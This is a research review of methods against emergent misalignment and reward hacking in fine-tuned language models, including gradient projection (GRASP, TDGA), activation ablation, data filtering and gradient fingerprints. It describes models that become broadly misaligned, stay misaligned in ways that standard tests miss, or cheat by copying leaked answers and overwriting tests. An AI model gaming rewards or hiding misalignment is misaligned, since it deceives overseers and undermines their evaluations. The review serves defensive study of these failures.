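On GSM8K, plain fine-tuning made the model worse, so a defence can score higher by keeping the model close to its original state. This could also explain SafeGrad's result, and Yi and colleagues' comparison can't rule it out because it omits the model's score before fine-tuning. The science questions are more informative because plain fine-tuning improved the model's score, by 10 points on the easier set and 7 on the harder one. GradShield kept 7 and 5 of those points, respectively. The differences are small, but if they reflect a real loss, the filter also discarded useful examples, since the harmful ones contained no science.

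Reddy and colleagues used harder tests, including competition mathematics and university-level questions, and trained each model with three random seeds. Models trained on the filtered data usually scored close to those trained on all the data. The filter removed 19.4% of a set of problems based on grade-school mathematics but only 7.9% of a set that includes competition problems, so it did not single out the hard problems. Within the sets, it tended to remove arithmetic word problems and simple requests for a Python function, and to keep algebra and differential equations.

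## Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave on subjects the training data didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice can also cause it.

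When the insecure code was requested for teaching, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. A common explanation is that the model learns what kind of author would write such answers and then imitates that author everywhere. On this account, every example teaches both a task (writing insecure code) and an unwanted trait (a malicious persona), so a filter that detected the trait would discard the whole dataset. Projection could keep the examples if the task and the trait change the model in different directions.

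Researchers usually measure the effect with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study, by Betley and colleagues, found misalignment in 20% of answers to these eight questions, which were selected afterwards, but in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such tests can also count a loss of capability as misalignment.

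### Filtering when every example is bad

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged every example, so the team used gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to misaligned answers, and discarded only part of the data.

When trained on all the data, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Discarding the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while discarding a random fifth barely changed it. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, produced the same rate as the full dataset. Choosing the 5% more carefully could lower the rate to about 20%, but filtering this heavily discards nearly all the examples that teach the task.

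Filtering works better when some of the data is good. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that were half benign and half misaligned, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores substantially reduced how "evil" a judge found the retrained model. The filter may not need to catch every bad example. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. If half of a health dataset is bad and a filter catches 80% of the bad examples, they make up about 17% of what remains, which is below that 25% level.

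However, a model can pass the standard test and still be misaligned in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even a model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt required it to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. A model trained on 5% also gave misaligned answers under this prompt. The few bad examples that a filter misses could therefore cause misalignment that the usual questions do not detect.

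The bad examples can also be hard to find. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), filtering student models' answers did not reduce misalignment when the training signal came from a misaligned teacher. The students wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's guidance on them. Before each update, a judge removed the misaligned and incoherent answers, which made up 15 to 20% of the total. The Llama student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter.

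### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call their projection method GRASP, for "gradient projection of associated spurious patterns". In detail, its three stages are:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the whole dataset, with no protection.
2. For each weight matrix, take the total change ΔW and compute its top singular vectors, u and v. Then discard the fine-tuned model.
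3. Fine-tune the original model again. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ before passing it to the optimiser.

Singular vectors come from splitting a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u). The largest piece is the best approximation of ΔW by a single pair of vectors. Stage 3 is the usual projection formula, with the matrix uvᵀ as the unwanted direction.

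For example, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let g have the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). Then uᵀgv = 3, and the projected gradient has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 4). GRASP removes only the link from the second input to the first output. The update can still change how the second input affects the second output, and how the first input affects the first output.

GRASP blocks one such link in every matrix that LoRA trains, for a total of 448 links in the 32-billion-parameter model below and 196 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The projection itself takes very little compute, but the developer has to fine-tune twice.

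### The assumptions behind it

The reason to expect the top direction to be the unwanted trait comes from splitting each example's gradient at a matrix into a trait part and a task part, gᵢ = sᵢ + tᵢ. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then make three assumptions:

- The trait is coherent. It has the same direction in every example, so sᵢ = αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ, where αᵢ is positive and averages ᾱ.
- The task is complex. The average task gradient M spreads over r directions of roughly equal strength, so its component along any one of them is at most |M|/√r. Individual examples vary around M independently, with a mean squared deviation of at most τ².
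- The trait is surprising. With N examples, ᾱ is much larger than both |M| and τ/√N. The original model does not expect a coding answer to come from a malicious author, so learning this association should produce large gradients.

Their first theorem says how well the top singular vectors then match the trait:

|u·u_S| |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2|M|/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

A value of 1 is a perfect match. The proof compares how fast the parts of ΔW grow. The trait's contributions total Nᾱ along one direction, while the task can contribute at most N|M|/√r along any single direction. The noise grows only with √N. If |M| is a quarter of ᾱ and r is 25, the task term is 0.1, so the match is at least 0.9 minus the noise term. More data shrinks the noise term but not the task term.

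By the second theorem, projection then removes almost all of the trait from later gradients. The fraction that remains is of order |M|/(ᾱ√r) plus 1/√N, and the loss to the task stays within the 1/√r bound given earlier.

The theorem gives no guarantee if the task is narrow or the trait is unsurprising. For example, if |M| is twice ᾱ and r is 4, the task term is 2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate because there is then no dominant spurious trait to remove. But the algorithm will still find a top direction and block it, even if that direction is the task.

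They suggest checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. In their medical and political experiments, the first was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, respectively, and later values fell off gradually. This supports the idea of one dominant direction but does not show that the direction is the trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it is. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice shifted a model's activations, even on unrelated text, in a direction associated with words such as "stocks" and "investments". Removing such shared shifts made fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training data, so what the examples share can include part of the task.

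The theorems also treat ΔW as a sum of gradients. That describes plain gradient descent with gradients that keep the same structure throughout training, but the experiments used AdamW.

### How Adam lets some of the direction back in

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its update can have a component along the unwanted direction even after projection has removed that component from the gradient. Suppose the unwanted direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the projected gradient is (0.6, −0.8). Their dot product is 0. On its first step, Adam scales both entries to about the same size, so the update is roughly proportional to (1, −1), which has a dot product of 0.2 with the unwanted direction.

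Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the leak to running averages that the optimiser built up before projection began. But GRASP projects from the first step of the second run. If the optimiser also starts that run with no stored averages, its momentum averages only projected gradients and has no component along the fixed direction. The rescaling is therefore the more likely cause. LoRA can add to the leak because training changes the factors B and A rather than the full matrix. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the product BA changes in proportion to gAᵀA + BBᵀg, which can have a component along uvᵀ even when g has none.

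The total leak is the component of ΔW along uvᵀ divided by the length of ΔW. In the model trained on medical advice, it averaged 0.718 across the 196 matrices after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP, a 49-fold reduction. The highest value after GRASP was 0.061. The paper does not report the leak for the larger model, which trained for up to three times as many passes through its data.

A ratio of 0.015 is small, but the digit-recognition experiment showed that components this small can still teach a model a behaviour, so the developer also has to test the model for that behaviour.

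### The insecure-code experiment

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the original insecure-code dataset and sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions. They scored misalignment with and without the incoherent answers. They measured task performance as the percentage of 1,000 new coding prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. An epoch is one pass through the data.

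| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Vulnerable code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
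| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP reduced measured misalignment to zero on both scores. The drop from 59.1% on the looser score overstates the change in the model's values, because that score also counts incoherent answers. On the stricter score, ordinary fine-tuning produced at most 32 misaligned answers out of 800, and the better version of CAFT produced at most four. A model with a true misalignment rate of 0.4% would still have about a 4% chance of producing no misaligned answers in 800.

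The original model already wrote vulnerable code on 39.9% of the prompts, so ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 54 points. GRASP achieved 97% of that gain after three epochs. But ordinary fine-tuning ran for only about two epochs, and after the same amount of training GRASP had achieved 86% of the gain and scored slightly below one version of CAFT. Projection therefore seems to slow learning, though an extra epoch largely makes up for it.

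The "task performance" score rises when the model writes more vulnerable code, so the experiment does not show that the model kept a useful skill, such as writing code that works. It is still a demanding test of whether projection can separate a narrow behaviour from a broad one, since both are harmful.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also did not report a test with coding cues in the prompt. Such cues brought out hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models, and they would be an obvious way to check for it here because GRASP deliberately preserves the insecure coding.

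### When the trait returns by another route

The labelled direction in the table comes from the fine-tuned model's own answers. A judge sorts the answers into aligned and misaligned, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Projection then works as in GRASP. It held misalignment to 0.6% and 1.0% on the two scores after one epoch, but a second epoch raised these to 3.3% and 9.8%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned new directions for the same persona.

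Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied a similar return of misalignment in more detail. They identified 20 features in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, and penalised any increase in them during fine-tuning. Over six kinds of bad advice and vulnerable code, this reduced misalignment by 93% after one epoch and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. With further epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

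Three tests suggest that the model had rerouted the trait around the penalised features:

- Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent the return, so those layers were not needed for it.
- Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while it wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present by that layer.
- A new search found other features in the same layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower.

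GRASP may resist rerouting better because it blocks a direction in every trained matrix and derives those directions from the changes that fine-tuning made. But the evidence covers only three epochs. GRASP never updates its directions, and each matrix can still change in every other direction, so longer training could still produce the unwanted behaviour through those unblocked directions.

### Removing the direction from activations

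The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT finds directions in the model's activations using principal components or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable features). A person or a labelling procedure then selects the misaligned ones. During fine-tuning, CAFT removes these directions from the activations every time the model processes an example, so strengthening the concepts they represent cannot help the model fit the data.

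According to Schreiber and Goldstein, CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold on the two models in its original tests. GRASP needs no such labels and does not alter the activations. It also scores better on insecure code, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the CAFT results probably do not come from a rerun in the same setup. The CAFT rows cite the original paper and lack one of the two misalignment scores.

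One experiment strongly supports intervening on activations rather than gradients. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left 27.5%. Removing the persona directions from the weight gradient had almost no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7%.

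The successful version also eliminated the narrow behaviour, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. This drop is partly an artefact, because the narrow behaviour was itself bad advice and Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale. Still, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the method removed only misalignment or the ability to play any bad character.

Nadaf's negative result does not directly contradict GRASP, because the two took their directions from different sources. In Nadaf's misaligned models, the persona directions accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change. In GRASP's medical experiment, the top singular direction accounted for about 60% of the squared size of the weight change. Blocking a direction along which the weights hardly move should have little effect on training.

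That explanation may be incomplete. Nadaf also built a set of directions from the weight changes of three misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from moving along them. Judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP's directions may fit better because they come from a first run on the same data rather than from other runs. Nadaf did not test GRASP.

### Medical advice and political slant

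The other two GRASP experiments trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one epoch. They replaced the original CAFT with a version that removes GRASP's own direction from the activations.

In the first, the model learned from 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The task score, from 0 to 5, measured how closely new medical answers followed the instructions for writing that bad advice.

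| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 |
| Removal from activations during training | 1.3 | 2.85 |
| Removal from activations only when answering | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without changing the task score. Removing the direction from the activations only when the model answers reduced misalignment slightly more, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 questions and engaged with only a third of the medical ones. Removing the direction during training gave the best task score. It produced about ten misaligned answers, compared with four for GRASP, but a difference that large would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time. GRASP is therefore not clearly better than removal from activations in this experiment.

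The political experiment used real Reddit posts about personal finance, 2,385 with a right-leaning slant and 1,022 neutral. A judge scored the model's writing on other political topics as 1 for right-leaning, 0 for left-leaning and 0.5 for neutral or mixed. The average was 0.336 before training, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 after GRASP, so GRASP removed more than half of the rightward drift. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the model from a left-leaning starting point towards the centre, so the comparison measures change from the original model rather than distance from neutrality.

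Of the three experiments, only this one has a task that a user might want the model to do, which is to give substantive financial advice. The model scored 0.99 out of 5 on this task after training with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, so the training made the advice worse, and a method could score higher just by changing the model less.

It is also the experiment where filtering would have been easiest, because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had already labelled each post's slant. They could have trained a model on the neutral posts alone, but they did not test this or any other sample filter.

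### Simpler defences

Stopping fine-tuning early may avoid much of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. Where misalignment appeared, it usually came after the model had learned most of the task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. Across all seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint, with a low of 75%. In Qwen3-235B, however, the early-stopped model was about as misaligned as the fully trained one when given hostile prompts.

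Adding good data can also reduce misalignment without discarding any samples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed in 5% more examples, made up of harmless questions with good answers. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. They compared this with a KL penalty towards the original model, and with adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights need not learn it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B on general questions and on the narrow task.

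| Defence | Code data, general | Code data, narrow | Medical data, general | Medical data, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 51.60 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 25.69 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| Added "evil" direction | 0.08 | 51.28 | 0.17 | 29.67 |
| Selected good data | 0.30 | 52.80 | 1.48 | 52.35 |

The selected data removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact, which is what GRASP aims to do. These results come from single runs, and answer length may explain part of the effect of good data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

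Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether models could still learn skills that a customer might want. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operator meanings, but the selected data did not. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 90.7% accuracy with no defence, 91.3% with 5% randomly chosen good data, and at most 66.0% with the added "evil" direction, which was no better than before training. GRASP has not been tested in this way, and its published comparisons include neither early stopping nor added data.

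## Projected gradients in reinforcement learning

GRASP finds its direction by training once on a fixed dataset, then restarts training. But in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, and a hack may not appear until training is well under way. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* introduced trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA) in May 2026. TDGA learns which directions clean training uses and discards the rest of each gradient, so it doesn't have to find the unwanted direction and needs neither a monitor nor an example of the hack.

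### How TDGA works

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that learned to hack. For each weight matrix, the researchers found the strongest output direction of the total weight change after 20 steps and again after 80. In the clean run, the cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.8. In the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Hacking therefore coincided with a change of direction, but the direction would probably also change in a model that started learning anything else new partway through training.

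TDGA has three stages:

1. Train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Compute the singular vectors of that change. Keep the K output directions u₁, …, u_K with the largest singular values σ₁, …, σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each matrix's gradient G with

G' = UΛUᵀG

Here the columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).

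TDGA projects the gradient onto the trusted subspace, and Λ scales the component along each trusted direction by that direction's share of the singular values. If K = 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with components of 2 and 2 along the trusted directions and 4 along an untrusted one becomes (2, 2, 0) under ordinary projection and (1.5, 0.5, 0) under TDGA. Relative to ordinary projection, the scaling turns the update about 27 degrees towards the stronger trusted direction. TDGA is an exact projection only when K = 1, because the single weight is then 1.

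The weights always add up to 1, so a larger K also shrinks the gradient that remains. With ten equal singular values, every trusted component would shrink to a tenth of its size. An optimiser like Adam would undo most of a uniform reduction, but not the unequal weighting.

TDGA is far more restrictive than GRASP, which blocks a single link in each matrix. In a matrix with 2,048 outputs, TDGA at rank 10 keeps ten output directions and discards the other 2,038. However, it does not restrict the input side, so the model can still learn to produce a trusted output in response to any input pattern, including one that gives it a chance to cheat. This may be one reason TDGA delays hacking but does not rule it out.

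### Maths problems that leak their answers

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by copying the ID. They measured true reward on up to 1,498 held-out problems with the loophole closed.

| Method | True reward after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Peak |
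|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

Ordinary training ended with a model that solved nothing once the leak was gone, while TDGA kept true reward above 0.5. But ordinary training had reached a true reward of 0.505 before it collapsed. Stopping it then would have given a reward only 0.005 to 0.024 lower than TDGA's after two epochs, and each score has a standard error of at least 0.013. TDGA's main benefit here is that the developer doesn't have to find the right time to stop, which would require a test without the leak.

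The two-epoch scores also make TDGA look more durable than it is. Under ordinary training, the reward from problems with the leak reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, as the model learned to copy. With TDGA at rank 1, the reward did not reach that level in 400 steps, but at ranks 5 and 10 TDGA prevented hacking only until about step 200. The batch settings imply 256 prompts per step with eight answers each, so two epochs would take about 190 steps, and the scores for ranks 5 and 10 would come from just before hacking began.

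A higher rank therefore gives the model more freedom to learn but resists hacking for less time. Peak true reward rose from 0.522 at rank 1 to 0.541 at rank 10. The researchers call the study preliminary and say that updating the trusted directions during training has already given positive results.

Several missing comparisons make it hard to say why TDGA works. The paper does not test a random subspace of the same rank or a much lower learning rate, either of which might also delay hacking because the model would learn everything more slowly. It also does not report results for a model trained without the leak or the true reward before training, so we cannot tell how much mathematics the TDGA models learned. At rank 1, true reward did not rise between the first and second epochs. The paper also lacks a filtering baseline and a breakdown by difficulty.

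The two baselines that failed limit how sharply the reward can vary, regardless of direction. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that hacks often exploit sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer, such as unusual formatting, earns an undeserved reward. Penalising large gradients steers training away from such peaks, and in their experiments this worked better than the usual KL penalty. But they do not show that penalising gradients avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong. A leaked answer that is always correct may well create such a region, since copying it is rewarded however the rest of the response is written.

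### Looking for the hacking direction

Moya and colleagues proved that a method needs information beyond the reward to separate hacks from correct answers. Suppose the two kinds of rewarded answer swapped labels. The model's answers, the rewards and the gradients would all stay the same, so a method that uses only these would make the same update. An update that reduces hacks under one labelling would therefore reduce correct answers under the other.

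TDGA gets its extra information from clean data, whereas Moya and colleagues get theirs from audits. In their simulations, a plain penalty on audited hacks at first reduced correct answers as well as hacks. After they projected out the penalty's component along the reward gradient, hacks fell and correct answers rose.

Removing a hacking direction, rather than keeping trusted ones, requires a direction specific to hacks. In July 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card looked for one in the LeetCode environment of Wong, Engels and Nanda. The researcher computed the average difference between paired hacked and clean solutions, then tested how well that direction picked out hacks among Qwen3-4B's own answers. Some pairs were written by hand and others came from the model. The researcher also tested a control direction from text about vampires and werewolves, and a direction from the true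 labels.

| Where the direction lies | True labels | Model's own pairs | Hand-written pairs | Vampires and werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| LoRA adapter outputs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The scores combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that get flagged), with more weight on precision:

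score = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The best result for weight gradients was 0.57, from a classifier that caught two thirds of the hacks and whose flags were right 55% of the time. Without labels, the best direction in weight gradients scored 0.44, not far above the meaningless control's 0.37.

That control had already revealed a flaw in an easier version of the experiment, where another model supplied some of the hacks. The researcher used each direction to send hacks to removable parameters, and the vampire direction cut hacking from 32% to zero, just as the real direction did. The vampire direction had probably separated the other model's text from text the trained model wrote itself. The same control would be worth running on any projection method.

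A direction that classifies samples poorly might still be useful to project out, because a component too small to detect in single samples can add up over thousands of them, as the preference for owls showed. However, the classification test gives little reason to think that these particular directions are specific to hacking.

Wu and Tang report much better separation. They took their shortcut direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, about things such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. When they compared a hack with a non-hack answer, the hack scored higher along this direction 97% of the time. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was only 51 to 57%. The shortcut direction also hardly changed during training, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between the directions measured before and after.

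The two results are hard to compare. Precision depends on how rare hacks are, while Wu and Tang's measure does not. Wu and Tang also scored answers from throughout runs in which hacking took over, whereas the July test used a checkpoint from when hacks had just appeared. But the direction was useful on the same model, Qwen3-4B. Wu and Tang's proportional cut in reward lowered hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the share of LeetCode problems solved from 11.5% to 20.1%.

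They also tried removing the direction from the activations while the model wrote its training answers. For Phi-4-mini, the hacking rate was 72.3% with this method, compared with 24.9% with the proportional cut. The direction was therefore more useful for deciding how much each answer should count than for changing the activations. They did not try removing anything from the gradient.

### Using gradients to select whole answers

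Gradients can also be used to monitor for reward hacking. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient that would make an answer more likely, using small LoRA adapters on five layers. They compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and call the result a fingerprint. They then sort the fingerprints into two clusters and use a strong language model to identify which cluster contains the hacks, based on 16 typical answers from each.

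The researchers tested GRIFT on the model and maths data used for TDGA, and on programming problems with a similar leak. To find out whether an answer was a hack, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right. On the maths problems, after ten training steps, 82% of answers in the cluster labelled clean were honest, compared with 34% in the other cluster. On the programming problems, the figures were 55 to 59% and about 9%.

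So gradients contain useful information about hacking, even though a single gradient direction classified answers poorly in the July test. A fingerprint keeps many dimensions, and the clusters do not depend on example pairs chosen in advance. GRIFT worked less well once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering tends to split the data into more even groups.

To suppress reward hacking, Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, and kept the rewarded ones. They then fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. One comparison method, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether it can already give the rewarded answer. The table shows accuracy with the hacks excluded.

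| Training | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the leak | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random rewarded answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 |

GRIFT's selection did best on both tasks, but it recovered only 37% of the gap between the checkpoint and clean training in mathematics and 22% in code. Its 2.1-point lead over TRACE in mathematics could easily be chance, since the test had only 440 problems.

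These scores cannot show whether filtering or projection works better, even though the model and data were the same. Wang and colleagues used a smaller, filtered test set on which even clean training reached only 48.4%. They also intervened only once, after reinforcement learning had stopped, while TDGA changes every update.

### Whether projection cures signal starvation

When the only rewarded answers to a hard problem are hacks, filtering them out leaves no gradient from that problem. Projection still leaves some gradient, but it may teach the model nothing about solving the problem, because the reward came from the hacks.

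In the earlier LeetCode example with two hacks and 14 honest failures, each hack had an advantage of +2.65. Projection would remove the push towards overwriting the tests but keep the push towards everything else in those two answers, including their wrong solutions to the problem. The model would therefore learn to prefer these two wrong solutions to the 14 other wrong ones.

A short calculation makes this more general. Suppose an answer consists of an attempt at the problem and a choice of whether to cheat, and that the model makes the two independently. Let R be the reward, R̄ its average, and s the gradient that makes the attempt more likely. If only cheating earns reward, R does not depend on the attempt, so the expected update to the attempt is

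E[(R − R̄)s] = E[R − R̄] · E[s] = 0

On average, then, the reward contains no information about how to solve the problem. Even a projection that removed all the cheating and nothing else would leave only noise from the particular answers in the batch.

In practice, the attempt and the cheating may be related, which could make matters worse. If hacks tend to come with careless attempts, the projected gradient still pushes the model towards carelessness. TRACE relies on a similar link, since it detects hacks by how little reasoning the model needs to reach the rewarded answer.

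Partial credit would change the calculation if it depended on the quality of the attempt. For example, an environment could run the real tests out of the model's reach and reward each one passed, so that a better attempt would earn more even in an answer that cheats. But a developer with such a score could use it in place of the hack's reward and wouldn't need to project gradients. The LeetCode environment's credit for code that compiles is too crude a measure of quality.

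Projection is easier to justify when an answer solves the problem but also overwrites the tests, as some answers did in the LeetCode runs. A broad filter would discard such an answer, and if it was the only correct solution in its group, the prompt would provide no training signal. Projection would keep the part of the update that favours correct code, provided that it does not overlap much with the direction for overwriting the tests.

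Another possibility is that a hacked answer contains sound reasoning even though it never reaches a solution. Some evidence from supervised training supports this. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write long solutions to 3,000 maths problems and fine-tuned other models on either the correct or the incorrect ones. Training only on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics that correct ones did. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised a small model's average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

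*Shape of Thought* (2025) explains such results by noting that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) adds that discarding wrong answers removes the most useful material for hard problems. Keeping only correct answers left 421 of 1,000 solutions, and most of those removed were long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems.

However, these experiments used honest attempts, and much of the benefit seems to come from learning a style. Yu and colleagues found that models improved even when trained only on problems they could already solve, and concluded that the models mainly learned a habit of structured, step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so it already has whatever habits those answers show.

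It is also unclear whether sound reasoning steps are what helps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds correctly, but never produced valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Since even correct answers to hard problems often lack sound reasoning, hacked answers are unlikely to be a good source of it.

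The value of projection also depends on the kind of hack. A model learns nothing about the problem by overwriting a test, but a leaked answer can help it find a derivation. *ExPO* (2025) gave a model the correct answer and asked it to explain how to reach it. The explanation often contained more correct steps than the model's usual attempt, and in one hard problem, knowing the answer let the model identify the key step. A response that uses a leaked ID could contain such a derivation, so TDGA's maths problems are a more promising case for projection than the LeetCode loophole.

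The closest direct evidence is the row for random rewarded answers in Wang and colleagues' table. Many of these answers used the leak. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy by 1.5 points in mathematics, or about seven problems out of 440, and lowered it by 3.7 points in code. Any sound reasoning in the hacked answers did not help much when the model learned from whole answers. The experiment does not show whether that reasoning would help after projection, and it does not separate hard problems from easy ones.

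Projection could still protect the learning signal indirectly, by keeping hacks rare. If each answer has a 90% chance of earning the reward by copying, 43% of groups of eight contain only rewarded answers, and these groups produce no gradient. A filter or penalty that keeps hacking from spreading has the same benefit.

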